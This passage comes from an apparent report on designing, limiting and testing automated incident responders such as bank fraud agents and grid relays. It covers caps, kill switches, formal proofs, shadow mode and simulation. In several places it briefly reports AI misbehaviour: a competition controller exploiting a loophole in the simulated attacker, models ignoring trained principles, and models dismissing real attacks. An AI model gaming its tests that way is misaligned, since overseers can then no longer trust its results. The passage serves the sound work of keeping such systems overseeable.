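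The model had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the team had already written rules and reference notes for every type of alert in the test. A stronger model might well help with an unfamiliar attack. The researchers suggest using fixed rules by default and calling the model when a case needs more interpretation. They did not measure how often the system would block innocent users. The 30 correct responses show that the program follows its rules, but not that the thresholds in those rules are right.

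### When most things look faulty at once

The AWS outage shows how blocks can do enormous harm together even when each one follows the rules for a single account. A load balancer distributes incoming requests among many servers, and a separate system regularly checks the servers and takes any that seem unhealthy out of service. On the morning of 20 October 2025, AWS was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully reached them, so some health checks failed even though the equipment was healthy.

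The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the checks. The delays then triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole zone, a group of data centres that AWS treats as a unit. For example, if an application has servers in three zones, each able to carry 40% of its traffic, removing one healthy zone leaves capacity for only 80% of the traffic.

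AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36, which returned the healthy equipment to service and stopped the connection errors. They turned automatic failover back on at 2:09 p.m. The company now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

Envoy, a widely used load-balancing program, already has a limit of this kind. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that the program normally sends traffic only to servers that pass their health checks. If fewer than half are available, and no reserve group has enough healthy servers to carry the load, it ignores the checks and sends traffic to either all the servers or none, as the operator has chosen.

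Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and each can handle 150. If four fail their checks and the load balancer stops using them, the other six receive about 167 each, and the overload can make them fail too. If the load balancer ignores the checks, each server receives 100 requests. No requests fail if the checks were wrong, and if they were right, 40% fail but the six good servers survive. By default, Envoy ignores the checks only when fewer than 50% of servers pass them, which is too late here because the group needs seven servers to handle the load. The operator should set the threshold according to spare capacity, at about 70% in this case. Sending traffic to no servers makes sense for a service that either works completely or not at all, since it gives the servers a chance to recover.

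The same reasoning applies to a bank whose responder normally blocks 20 accounts an hour. If the alarms were unrelated, the chance of more than 40 blocks in an hour would be about one in 40,000. A sudden count of 2,000 must therefore have a shared cause, which could be a mass theft of passwords or a faulty update to the fraud model. If the two are equally common, the bank cannot tell from the surge alone which has happened.

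The cap of 40 stops the responder from treating the surge as 2,000 separate decisions, but releasing every payment above the cap could be worse than having no cap. If each wrongful block costs £400 and each missed fraud costs £1,000, blocking all 2,000 accounts has an expected cost of £400,000, while letting all their payments through has an expected cost of £1 million. The responder should hold the suspicious payments briefly and escalate the whole surge as one case. If an analyst finds that 19 of 20 randomly chosen customers are honest, that is strong evidence that the model is at fault.

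An attacker might trigger a surge of alarms to use up the cap. Separate caps for each detection rule would limit this, because a surge of alarms about new recipients would not stop the responder from blocking accounts with stolen passwords. The bank should also cap holds, perhaps as a share of all payments, since even a short hold on half the country's wages would do serious harm.

The specification must also name someone who can switch the responder off and what replaces it while it is off. AWS engineers disabled automatic failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after the problem was detected, then ran without it for more than four and a half hours. A bank could prepare a simpler fallback, such as holding only large payments to new recipients.

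### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

The guidance on AI in industrial plant from CISA and ASD's ACSC has the support of nine government agencies in seven countries, but it is advice rather than law. Much of it could go directly into a specification. It recommends setting performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to systems without AI, and letting the operator, rather than the supplier, switch AI features on or off. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether an operator or the AI closed a valve.

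The guidance is weaker on numbers for false alarms. Its example of a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures includes targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare". An operator could set a limit, such as two a month, so that everyone would know when the system had exceeded it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and treats power grids and payments differently. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act is not aimed at systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an ordinary relay with a fixed threshold should fall outside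 it, although a learned model that decides when to open the breaker could be covered.

The Act also classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. A model that freezes someone's wages on suspicion of fraud is therefore generally not high-risk. The exception helps banks act quickly against criminals, but a wrongful freeze can do as much harm as a refused loan. EU data-protection law gives some protection by restricting fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, though its exceptions can cover fraud monitoring that another law authorises.

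According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed those for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

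One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show they comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra year is still useful to a grid company because protection equipment may stay in service for decades, and the company can design in logs and a way to stop the system instead of adding them later.

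### Written rules for general-purpose models

An agent's developer has usually trained it to follow written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, before a bank adds its own rules.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. It advises the model to pause for confirmation before a destructive step, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It tells the model to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, on the grounds that the model's judgement is not yet good enough. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one against attacking power grids, water systems or financial systems.

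The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on an order of authority among OpenAI, the company using the model and the individual user. Under the spec, an agent should stay within the scope it has agreed with them, avoid unnecessary side effects and check before doing something hard to undo. It should not intervene on its own initiative to prevent a crime it suspects someone else of planning.

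These principles would discourage an agent from emailing the police about the £9,000 transfer, but they don't cover whether it should release the payment. Declining to act is usually the safest choice in a conversation, but when an agent doesn't act on a payment, the bank's default determines whether the money leaves or the customer waits.

Training on a document also does not guarantee that a model will follow it, as the summer audits by Lynch and colleagues showed. A bank should therefore expect the developer's principles to make bad proposals rarer, and rely on the gate to stop the rest.

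### Cases nobody foresaw

Critics of fixed rules object that nobody can foresee every case, and the AWS outage supports this objection. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data program if that program failed to respond, but had not planned for it to return invalid data. The program did so during the outage, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

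A specification can include a rule for any input that makes no sense, such as treating it as silence. More importantly, many rules work without anyone predicting what will go wrong. The 24-hour limit restricts the action without having to describe the event, so it works whether the cause is a bad model, a forged document or a mistake no one has imagined. Ride-through rules for power equipment also apply whatever caused the disturbance.

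Limits can still do harm in a real emergency. If criminals steal 5,000 customers' passwords, a cap of 40 blocks an hour is far too low, so the bank needs an override. For example, the duty manager could raise the cap for two hours after recording the reason. Overrides can become routine, so the bank should count them. If managers raise the cap every week, either the cap is too low or they are raising it without considering whether they need to.

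Another option is to let an agent use its judgement only to make an action milder, such as turning a proposed block into a hold when it finds an innocent explanation. This protects honest customers from an overconfident agent, but it doesn't protect fraud victims, because the agent may dismiss real fraud, just as the models in Canale's security test dismissed real attacks. A person should therefore review a random sample of the agent's milder decisions.

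Rules work worst when waiting for a person would be disastrous and the right action depends on details that nobody could list beforehand. A responder with broad freedom might then do better than one bound by fixed rules. Such cases are a good reason to widen a particular limit once the bank has evidence that the responder handles them well, but not to remove limits in general, because the bank would then risk the responder's mistakes every day for a benefit on very few days.

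### What a proof can settle

Even a short gate can behave in more ways than anyone can test. A gate with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but over ten successive steps the number of possible sequences has 61 digits. A formal proof covers all of them through mathematical reasoning about the program, and a computer checks each step.

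Until recently, formal verification took experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A payment gate is a different kind of program, but it can be much smaller than many software libraries, so verifying its rules should be feasible.

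Separating the model from the gate makes such a proof possible. A proof about the gate can cover any proposal the model might make, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a fraud model is right about a customer. If the gate never permits a 41st account block within 60 minutes without approval, that remains true after the bank replaces the model.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 specified starting points in those libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory, but the proofs do not show that they calculate the right answer.

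Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services, but the 24-hour rule supports their claim. The careless version of that rule limited each single block to a day. A computer could have proved that a gate obeyed it, even if repeated blocks kept customers locked out for months. Before asking for a proof, a bank should have someone try to defeat the rule's purpose while obeying its exact wording.

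The software around the verified part can also fail. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a formally verified encryption library from Cryspen that produced wrong results because of a bug in a component it relied on. It also sharply criticises how Cryspen disclosed the bug. A week later, Bhargavan wrote for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company was revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified.

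A useful claim about the payment gate would name the rule, the program version and the assumptions. One assumption is that the bank's clock is right. Another is that no other program can freeze an account, since a forgotten tool in the debt-collection department could break the 24-hour rule without going through the gate.

A proof can also show that the log contains a human decision, but not that the person thought about it. An employee who clicks "keep blocked" 300 times an hour satisfies the rule every time. A proof cannot show that 97.5% of payments scored at 0.975 are fraudulent, because that share depends on how customers and criminals behave this month.

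## Testing a responder before and during use

Developers need testing to find out how many honest customers a responder stops, even if they have proved that its payment gate obeys its rules. They usually start with safe, inexpensive tests on past data and end with live ones. Good results in one kind of test don't replace the next, because each kind leaves out something that matters in use.

### Replaying past data

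In a replay, the developer feeds old events to the responder in their original order and records what it would have done. A bank can run a year of payments through a new model overnight and count how many known frauds it would have stopped. For each payment, the model's input must include only what the bank knew at the time. If investigators labelled a recipient as a money mule a month after the payment and the label is still in the data, the replay can overstate how well the model detects fraud.

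The main weakness of replay is that past data do not change in response to the responder's actions. If an engineer replays the voltages from a stormy day to a controller that would disconnect a 40 MW data centre, the next recorded voltage is the same whether or not the controller acts. The test therefore cannot show that the disconnection raises the voltage and makes neighbouring sites disconnect, and a responder that starts such cascades could pass a replay of every day on record.

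Trading firms have the same problem when they test programs on historical orders. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that a program's first order already makes the market different from the one in which later traders placed their orders, and that the replay becomes less realistic the more the program trades.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared a replay of real orders with a simulated market. In the replay, they inserted single orders for twice the number of shares available at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its historical path because the old orders kept arriving unchanged. In the simulated market, they placed large orders among 100 simple trading programs that responded to prices, and the price settled at a new level. Nobody can observe how a real market would have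 moved without a particular order, so Balch and colleagues could not say for certain which test was more realistic.

### Payments whose outcome nobody sees

Replay also depends on knowing which past events were bad, and a bank often cannot know this about payments it blocked. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending and bail. A lender must make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays it, and a court must release a defendant to find out whether they return for trial.

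*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model fraud detector on 16,140 real payments, 813 of them fraudulent. An earlier system had allowed all of these payments, so the test cannot show whether the new detector would have cleared honest customers whom the earlier system stopped.

Some fraud teams label every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that the next model then learns to repeat the previous one's mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 blocked payments were honest car purchases, the new model learns to treat car purchases as fraud and may block more of them. Its test results will look good because the test data contain the same wrong labels.

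One remedy is to let a small random share of suspicious payments through and observe the outcomes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel company Booking.com, describes this kind of control group as common in online commerce. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* proposed a similar use of randomness at the payments company Stripe.

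Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments of under £50 a month, all with a stated fraud probability of at least 0.975. It releases 200 of them (2%), chosen at random. If the stated probabilities are accurate, no more than about five of the 200 should be legitimate. If 40 turn out to be legitimate, the bank can estimate that 20% of the small payments it blocks are legitimate, with a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. At an average of £40, the 160 fraudulent payments cost the bank £6,400 in refunds.

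This estimate applies only to small payments, since the model may be better or worse at judging large ones. It also takes time. Tax and colleagues say that reports of fraud can take days or weeks to arrive, and some victims never notice a small loss. A bank that counts every payment without a complaint as honest will overestimate its wrongful blocks.

Releasing a payment that the bank believes is probably a theft raises a serious ethical objection. The customer has not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the money goes to criminals even if the bank refunds her. At the least, the bank should cap the amount, refund any loss without waiting for a claim, and exclude customers it knows to be vulnerable from the test. It should also exclude romance scams and similar cases, where one successful payment may strengthen the fraudster's hold on the victim.

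The law also limits which blocked payments a bank can release as a test. A British bank that suspects money comes from crime generally needs the National Crime Agency's consent before moving it, and no bank may release a payment to someone under sanctions to improve its statistics. In these cases, the bank can instead thoroughly investigate a random sample of blocks. This is slower, and investigators can be wrong, but nobody loses money. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends some randomness in choosing insurance claims to investigate, because insurers who look only at the most suspicious claims can misjudge what fraud looks like.

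Letting a random sample of blocked events through is unacceptable where a mistake could injure someone. A grid company cannot leave one suspected short circuit in 50 connected to test whether its relays were right. It doesn't need to, because recordings of current and voltage usually show afterwards whether there was a fault.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the responder receives live data and logs what it would have done, but cannot act. The developer finds out whether data arrive late or incomplete, whether the responder is fast enough, and how many cases it would send to reviewers. If it would escalate 900 payments an hour to a team that can handle 60, the bank can discover this without delaying any payments.

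Shadow mode also supplies some of the missing outcomes. If the new responder would have blocked 300 payments that the current system passed, the bank can wait two months and count how many were legitimate. Payments that the current system blocks still have no outcome.

The log can overstate how often the responder would act. If the responder would have frozen an account on Monday, that account could not have caused four more alarms by Friday, but the log contains all five. The bank should therefore count accounts as well as alarms. Shadow mode also cannot show how customers, reviewers and criminals would respond, since none of them experiences the responder's actions.

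### How many harmless cases are enough

Suppose a responder in shadow mode would have blocked none of n honest payments. The true rate of wrongful blocks may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the payments are independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful blocks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to articles from 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. Eypasch and colleagues advise using it only for more than 30 cases.

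To show that a responder wrongly blocks fewer than one in 10,000 honest payments, a bank needs to test it on about 30,000 honest payments without a wrongful block. If there is one wrongful block, the bank needs about 47,000 payments to support the same claim. Even then, a bank that handles a million honest payments a day could be blocking up to 100 of them.

The bank needs more cases if they are related. If it tests m payments from each customer, and ρ measures how alike the results for one customer are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the number required is roughly

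30,000 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ten payments per customer and ρ at 0.5, the bank needs 165,000 payments. If the responder always treats a customer's payments alike, the bank needs 300,000 payments from 30,000 customers.

The harmless cases must also include ones that look alarming. A random sample of 30,000 honest payments might contain only 30 large transfers to new recipients. If the responder blocks 5% of such transfers, there is about a one in five chance that it blocks none of the 30 and appears to make no mistakes on them. The bank should collect several thousand house deposits, car purchases and first payments to builders, and report the results for each group separately. The equivalent harmless case for a relay is heavy load on a healthy line, and for a stock exchange it is a sharp price move after real news.

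The test should also cover changes the company makes. Tax and colleagues expect false alarms to surge whenever a new version of a website changes how honest customers behave, because a detector that looks for novelty cannot distinguish behavior caused by a new checkout page from a new kind of fraud.

Some industries can never collect enough real cases. A relay that is exposed to ten disturbances a year would take 3,000 years to reach 30,000, so engineers have to create disturbances artificially.

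### Simulated power grids

In a closed-loop simulation, the responder's action changes what happens next, so a cascade can develop. The best-known example for power grids is Grid2Op, free software from the French grid operator RTE. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), it calculates power flows in five-minute steps and includes line limits, planned maintenance and sudden outages. After a line disconnects, the controller must wait before reconnecting it. The L2RPN ("Learning to Run a Power Network") competitions, in which automatic operators try to keep a simulated grid running, have used Grid2Op since 2020.

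Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several such operators on a small grid with 14 substations, over simulated periods of 28 days. With no action, the grid survived for an average of 10.5% of the period, or about three days. The best operator, which searches through possible sequences of actions before choosing one, kept it running for 98.4%. One operator, trained with a standard learning method, did much worse than doing nothing, lasting only 1.1%, or about seven hours. Every test should therefore include an idle responder for comparison.

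The successful operators also do nothing most of the time. In Zetto and colleagues' basic version, the operator acts only when the most heavily loaded line reaches 98% of its limit. They note that competitors have used a threshold like this since the first competition.

A simulated test can reward behaviour that would be useless in reality. In the 2026 competition, an artificial opponent attacked lines on a grid with 118 substations, but it called off an attack if any line it could target in the same region was already out of service. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, exploited this rule by having their controller keep one such line disconnected in each region. They tested the effect on 764 week-long scenarios.

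| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The trick prevented almost all the attacks, but a real storm can still hit a region where one line is already out. On a real grid, opening a healthy line would remove a spare route for power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain the trick and report the result without it, which shows that most of the controller's success did not depend on it. Without that comparison, a grid company might have copied a harmful practice.

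Repeated testing can also produce a design that suits the test rather than the task. The team ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the same 208 scenarios, so the organisers' final test used 208 hidden ones. The controller completed 189 of these, up from 184, but its score fell from 72.9 to 64.4. The score also counts costs and wasted renewable energy. An alternative choice of lines to disconnect beat the original by 16.5 points on ten scenarios in one phase but lost by 4.2 in the next, so ten scenarios were too few to choose between them.

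### Simulated markets

Simulated markets are harder to trust than simulated power grids, because software can calculate how current flows through a line but not how traders will react. Researchers have tried simulating traders with simple programs, like those of Balch and colleagues, and with models trained on real orders. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a model of the second kind, which can generate other traders' orders in response to the program under test.

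*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) used a simulated market to test protective rules for language-model trading agents. The researchers measured how often three commercial models chose to buy or sell in various situations, then had hundreds of agents trade one stock using those probabilities. A large outside sale on its own lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents that behaved like a DeepSeek model, the price fell by 17.3%, because the agents sold as it dropped.

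Freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall brought the drop back to 9.2%, as did a set of limits that included halting any agent that had lost 3%. But when the agents instead sold everything at a 3% loss, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. In a replay, each of these sales would have looked like a sensible way to avoid a larger loss.

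In calm hours, the freeze needlessly halted the DeepSeek-like agents 0.6 times an hour on average and agents modelled on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. A looser threshold cut these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still prevented most of the damage. The figures depend on the invented market, in which some traders always bought when the price fell below a fixed true value. The finding that selling spreads a fall while halting contains it is more likely to hold elsewhere, because selling pushes prices down further and halting does not.

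### Deliberate failures

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, in a simulation or on real equipment, to see what the responder does. Malik (2026) tested a learned controller this way in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The controller lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps on a small simulated grid, but only 50 when the test disconnected a line. The study had only 20 to 30 runs of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

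A developer can also test the responder by corrupting its inputs. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to the fraud scores in their simulation of Pix fraud. At one level of noise, the scores' ability to rank payments fell only from 0.94 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the share of money lost under the automatic blocking rule rose from 12% to 20%. A bank could run the same test with missing fields, late data and a clock that is five minutes wrong.

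Internet companies test live systems by deliberately causing faults in them. In 2011 Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The practice was useful in September 2014, when Amazon had to restart many of the machines that Netflix rented. Of more than 2,700 Netflix database servers, 218 restarted and 22 did not come back. Netflix reported that its software replaced them automatically and that customers noticed no interruption. A company can run such tests only if it has spare machines and can stop the experiment quickly, and random disconnection would be an unacceptable way to test a hospital's power line.

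Grid companies can instead test equipment before it enters service. In its May 2026 alert on large computing sites, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asks transmission owners to set up such tests for data centres. Where possible, engineers should run the site at full load and at no load, and raise and lower the voltage by 10%, with the computers installed and working. They should also check that the protection works as designed, and repeat some tests after a significant change to the site.

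These tests would catch many wrong settings, but not the one that mattered most in Virginia in 2024, which made sites disconnect after counting three dips. Those dips were much deeper than 10%. It would help to also feed the site's controller a recording of several dips in a row. Testing one site at a time cannot show that 60 others have the same settings, so the grid company also has to compare settings and simulate the sites together.

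### Releasing in stages and running drills

In a staged release, the operator gives the responder real authority over a small part of the flow, such as 1% of customers chosen at random. If nothing goes wrong, the operator extends that authority to 10% and then to everyone. The operator can also add actions in stages, allowing only flags for the first month, then holds, and later blocks.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for signs of attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, so it had already gone to customers everywhere when the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. The company's review found that earlier tests could not have revealed the fault because they used a setting that accepted any value in the field that caused the crash. CrowdStrike has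 since released such updates in stages.

Staged release works badly for dangers that appear only when many responders act together. In the simulated market, a false news headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek-like agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. An operator who checked at 100 agents would have seen almost no sign of the danger at 200. Operators should therefore simulate the next stage, as well as review the last one, before adding more responders.

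Drills test the people who work with the responder. A bank can send an unannounced test case to the analyst on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the decision. It can also switch the responder off for an hour to check that the switch and the fallback both work. In the British air traffic failure of August 2023, the on-call specialist took more than three hours to arrive, and a drill on an earlier public holiday might have revealed that delay.

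Testing a responder on one case reveals little about how it will handle many at once. A company with driverless cars should simulate several hundred requests for help within a few minutes, using a copy of its control room so that no real car has to wait. Staff who know the date of a drill will be unusually well prepared, so some drills should be unannounced. A bank should use test accounts for unannounced drills so that it doesn't freeze a real customer's money.

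### What to measure in use

After the responder is released, the operator needs a few measures that staff can calculate the same way every week. All of them can mislead, especially if managers' bonuses depend on them.

| Measure | How it can mislead | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | A count of successful complaints falls if customers give up or staff reject more complaints | Follow a random sample of all blocks to the end |
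| Time to release | The average leaves out accounts that are still frozen | Report how many blocks are still open after one day and after seven |
| Harm averted | The bank counts every blocked payment as a prevented loss | Compare losses with those of a randomly chosen group without the responder |
| Further alarms per action | A short time window misses later effects | Use several windows, and subtract the alarms expected anyway |
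| Human overrides | Few overrides may mean accurate proposals or careless reviewers | Plant wrong proposals and count how many reviewers catch |
| Unanswered escalations | Staff can click "received" without deciding anything | Count only decisions with a recorded reason |

The average time to release can greatly understate how long freezes last because it omits accounts that are still frozen. If a bank freezes 100 accounts, releases 90 within a day and still has the other ten frozen two months later, its average is under one day.

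Harm averted is the easiest figure to inflate when it is calculated by adding up blocked payments. A fraudster who tries the same £1,000 theft three times adds £3,000 to the total, and a wrongly blocked car purchase adds £9,000. Suppose the bank reports £25,000 of stopped fraud per 100,000 customers. If 100,000 customers with the responder lose £30,000 to fraud and a random group of 100,000 without it loses £40,000, the responder has prevented only £10,000.

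The number of further alarms per action is an estimate of r, the average number of trips that one trip causes. If 200 actions are followed by a total of 60 alarms, each within five minutes of an action, and 20 alarms would normally occur in those periods, each action seems to cause 0.2 further alarms on average. In Virginia in July 2026, the second wave of disconnections came about a minute after the first, so a 30-second window would have missed it. A long window can include alarms that the action didn't cause, because a storm can cause both the action and the later alarms.

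An operator can usually improve one measure by making another worse. For example, a responder that never blocks has no wrongful blocks, and one that never escalates has no unanswered escalations. Managers should therefore see the measures together, along with the number of actions of each kind.

### When to withdraw authority

Before releasing a responder, the operator should set the conditions for withdrawing its authority, because afterwards there will always be a reason to wait another week. For most measures, the condition can be a number. Suppose a bank accepts an average of five confirmed wrongful blocks a week and withdraws the power to block after any week with 12 or more. If the blocks are independent and the average stays at five, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in three and a half years. If the average doubles to ten, the rule takes about three weeks to trigger.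 If it quadruples, the rule will almost certainly trigger in the first week.

The bank should withdraw the responder's authority at once if the responder does something its specification forbids, such as blocking a 41st account within the hour without approval. The gate has then failed, and the bank can no longer rely on any of its limits. The bank should do the same if it loses the data it needs to measure mistakes, because a week without reported errors is then no evidence that the responder made none. A new model should start again in shadow mode rather than keep the old model's authority, however small the change seems.

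A bank can withdraw some of a responder's powers and leave others in place. A responder that can no longer block payments can still hold them, and if it loses that power too, it can still escalate them if reviewers have time. Before restoring any lost power, the bank should find what caused the failure, reproduce it in a test and show that the corrected version passes.

An automatic withdrawal rule has its own risks. Fraudsters could trigger it by submitting hundreds of false complaints, or a real wave of thefts could trigger it by producing more wrongful blocks just when customers most need protection. A sensible compromise is to switch from blocks to short holds at once and have a named manager decide within an hour what happens next. On a power grid, an engineer who distrusts a relay has to switch to a backup relay or take the line out of service, because just turning the relay off would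 leave the line unprotected.

### Trips that nobody can explain

A harmless trip can be an early warning, like those of the railway transformers on the morning of Spain's blackout, but engineers tend to investigate only trips that cause damage. If 50 solar plants share a voltage threshold that is too low, only one of them may trip on an ordinary day. Engineers who investigate that trip could correct all 50 settings before a day when the voltage is high everywhere.

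The investigation needs evidence from the moment of the trip. In its alert, NERC therefore asks for data-centre recorders that store low-resolution data continuously and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. The equivalent for a bank is a log of the score, the data behind it, the rule applied and the model version.

A large bank could not examine every wrongful block in this depth, but most have a known explanation, such as a new recipient and an unusual amount. The bank can group these and study a sample. Blocks that cannot be explained from the log should be few enough to investigate one by one, even if the customer never complained. Each investigation should produce a cause, a list of other systems that share it, and a new case for the replay tests. If the investigators cannot find a cause, the bank should limit the responder to milder actions in similar cases until they do.
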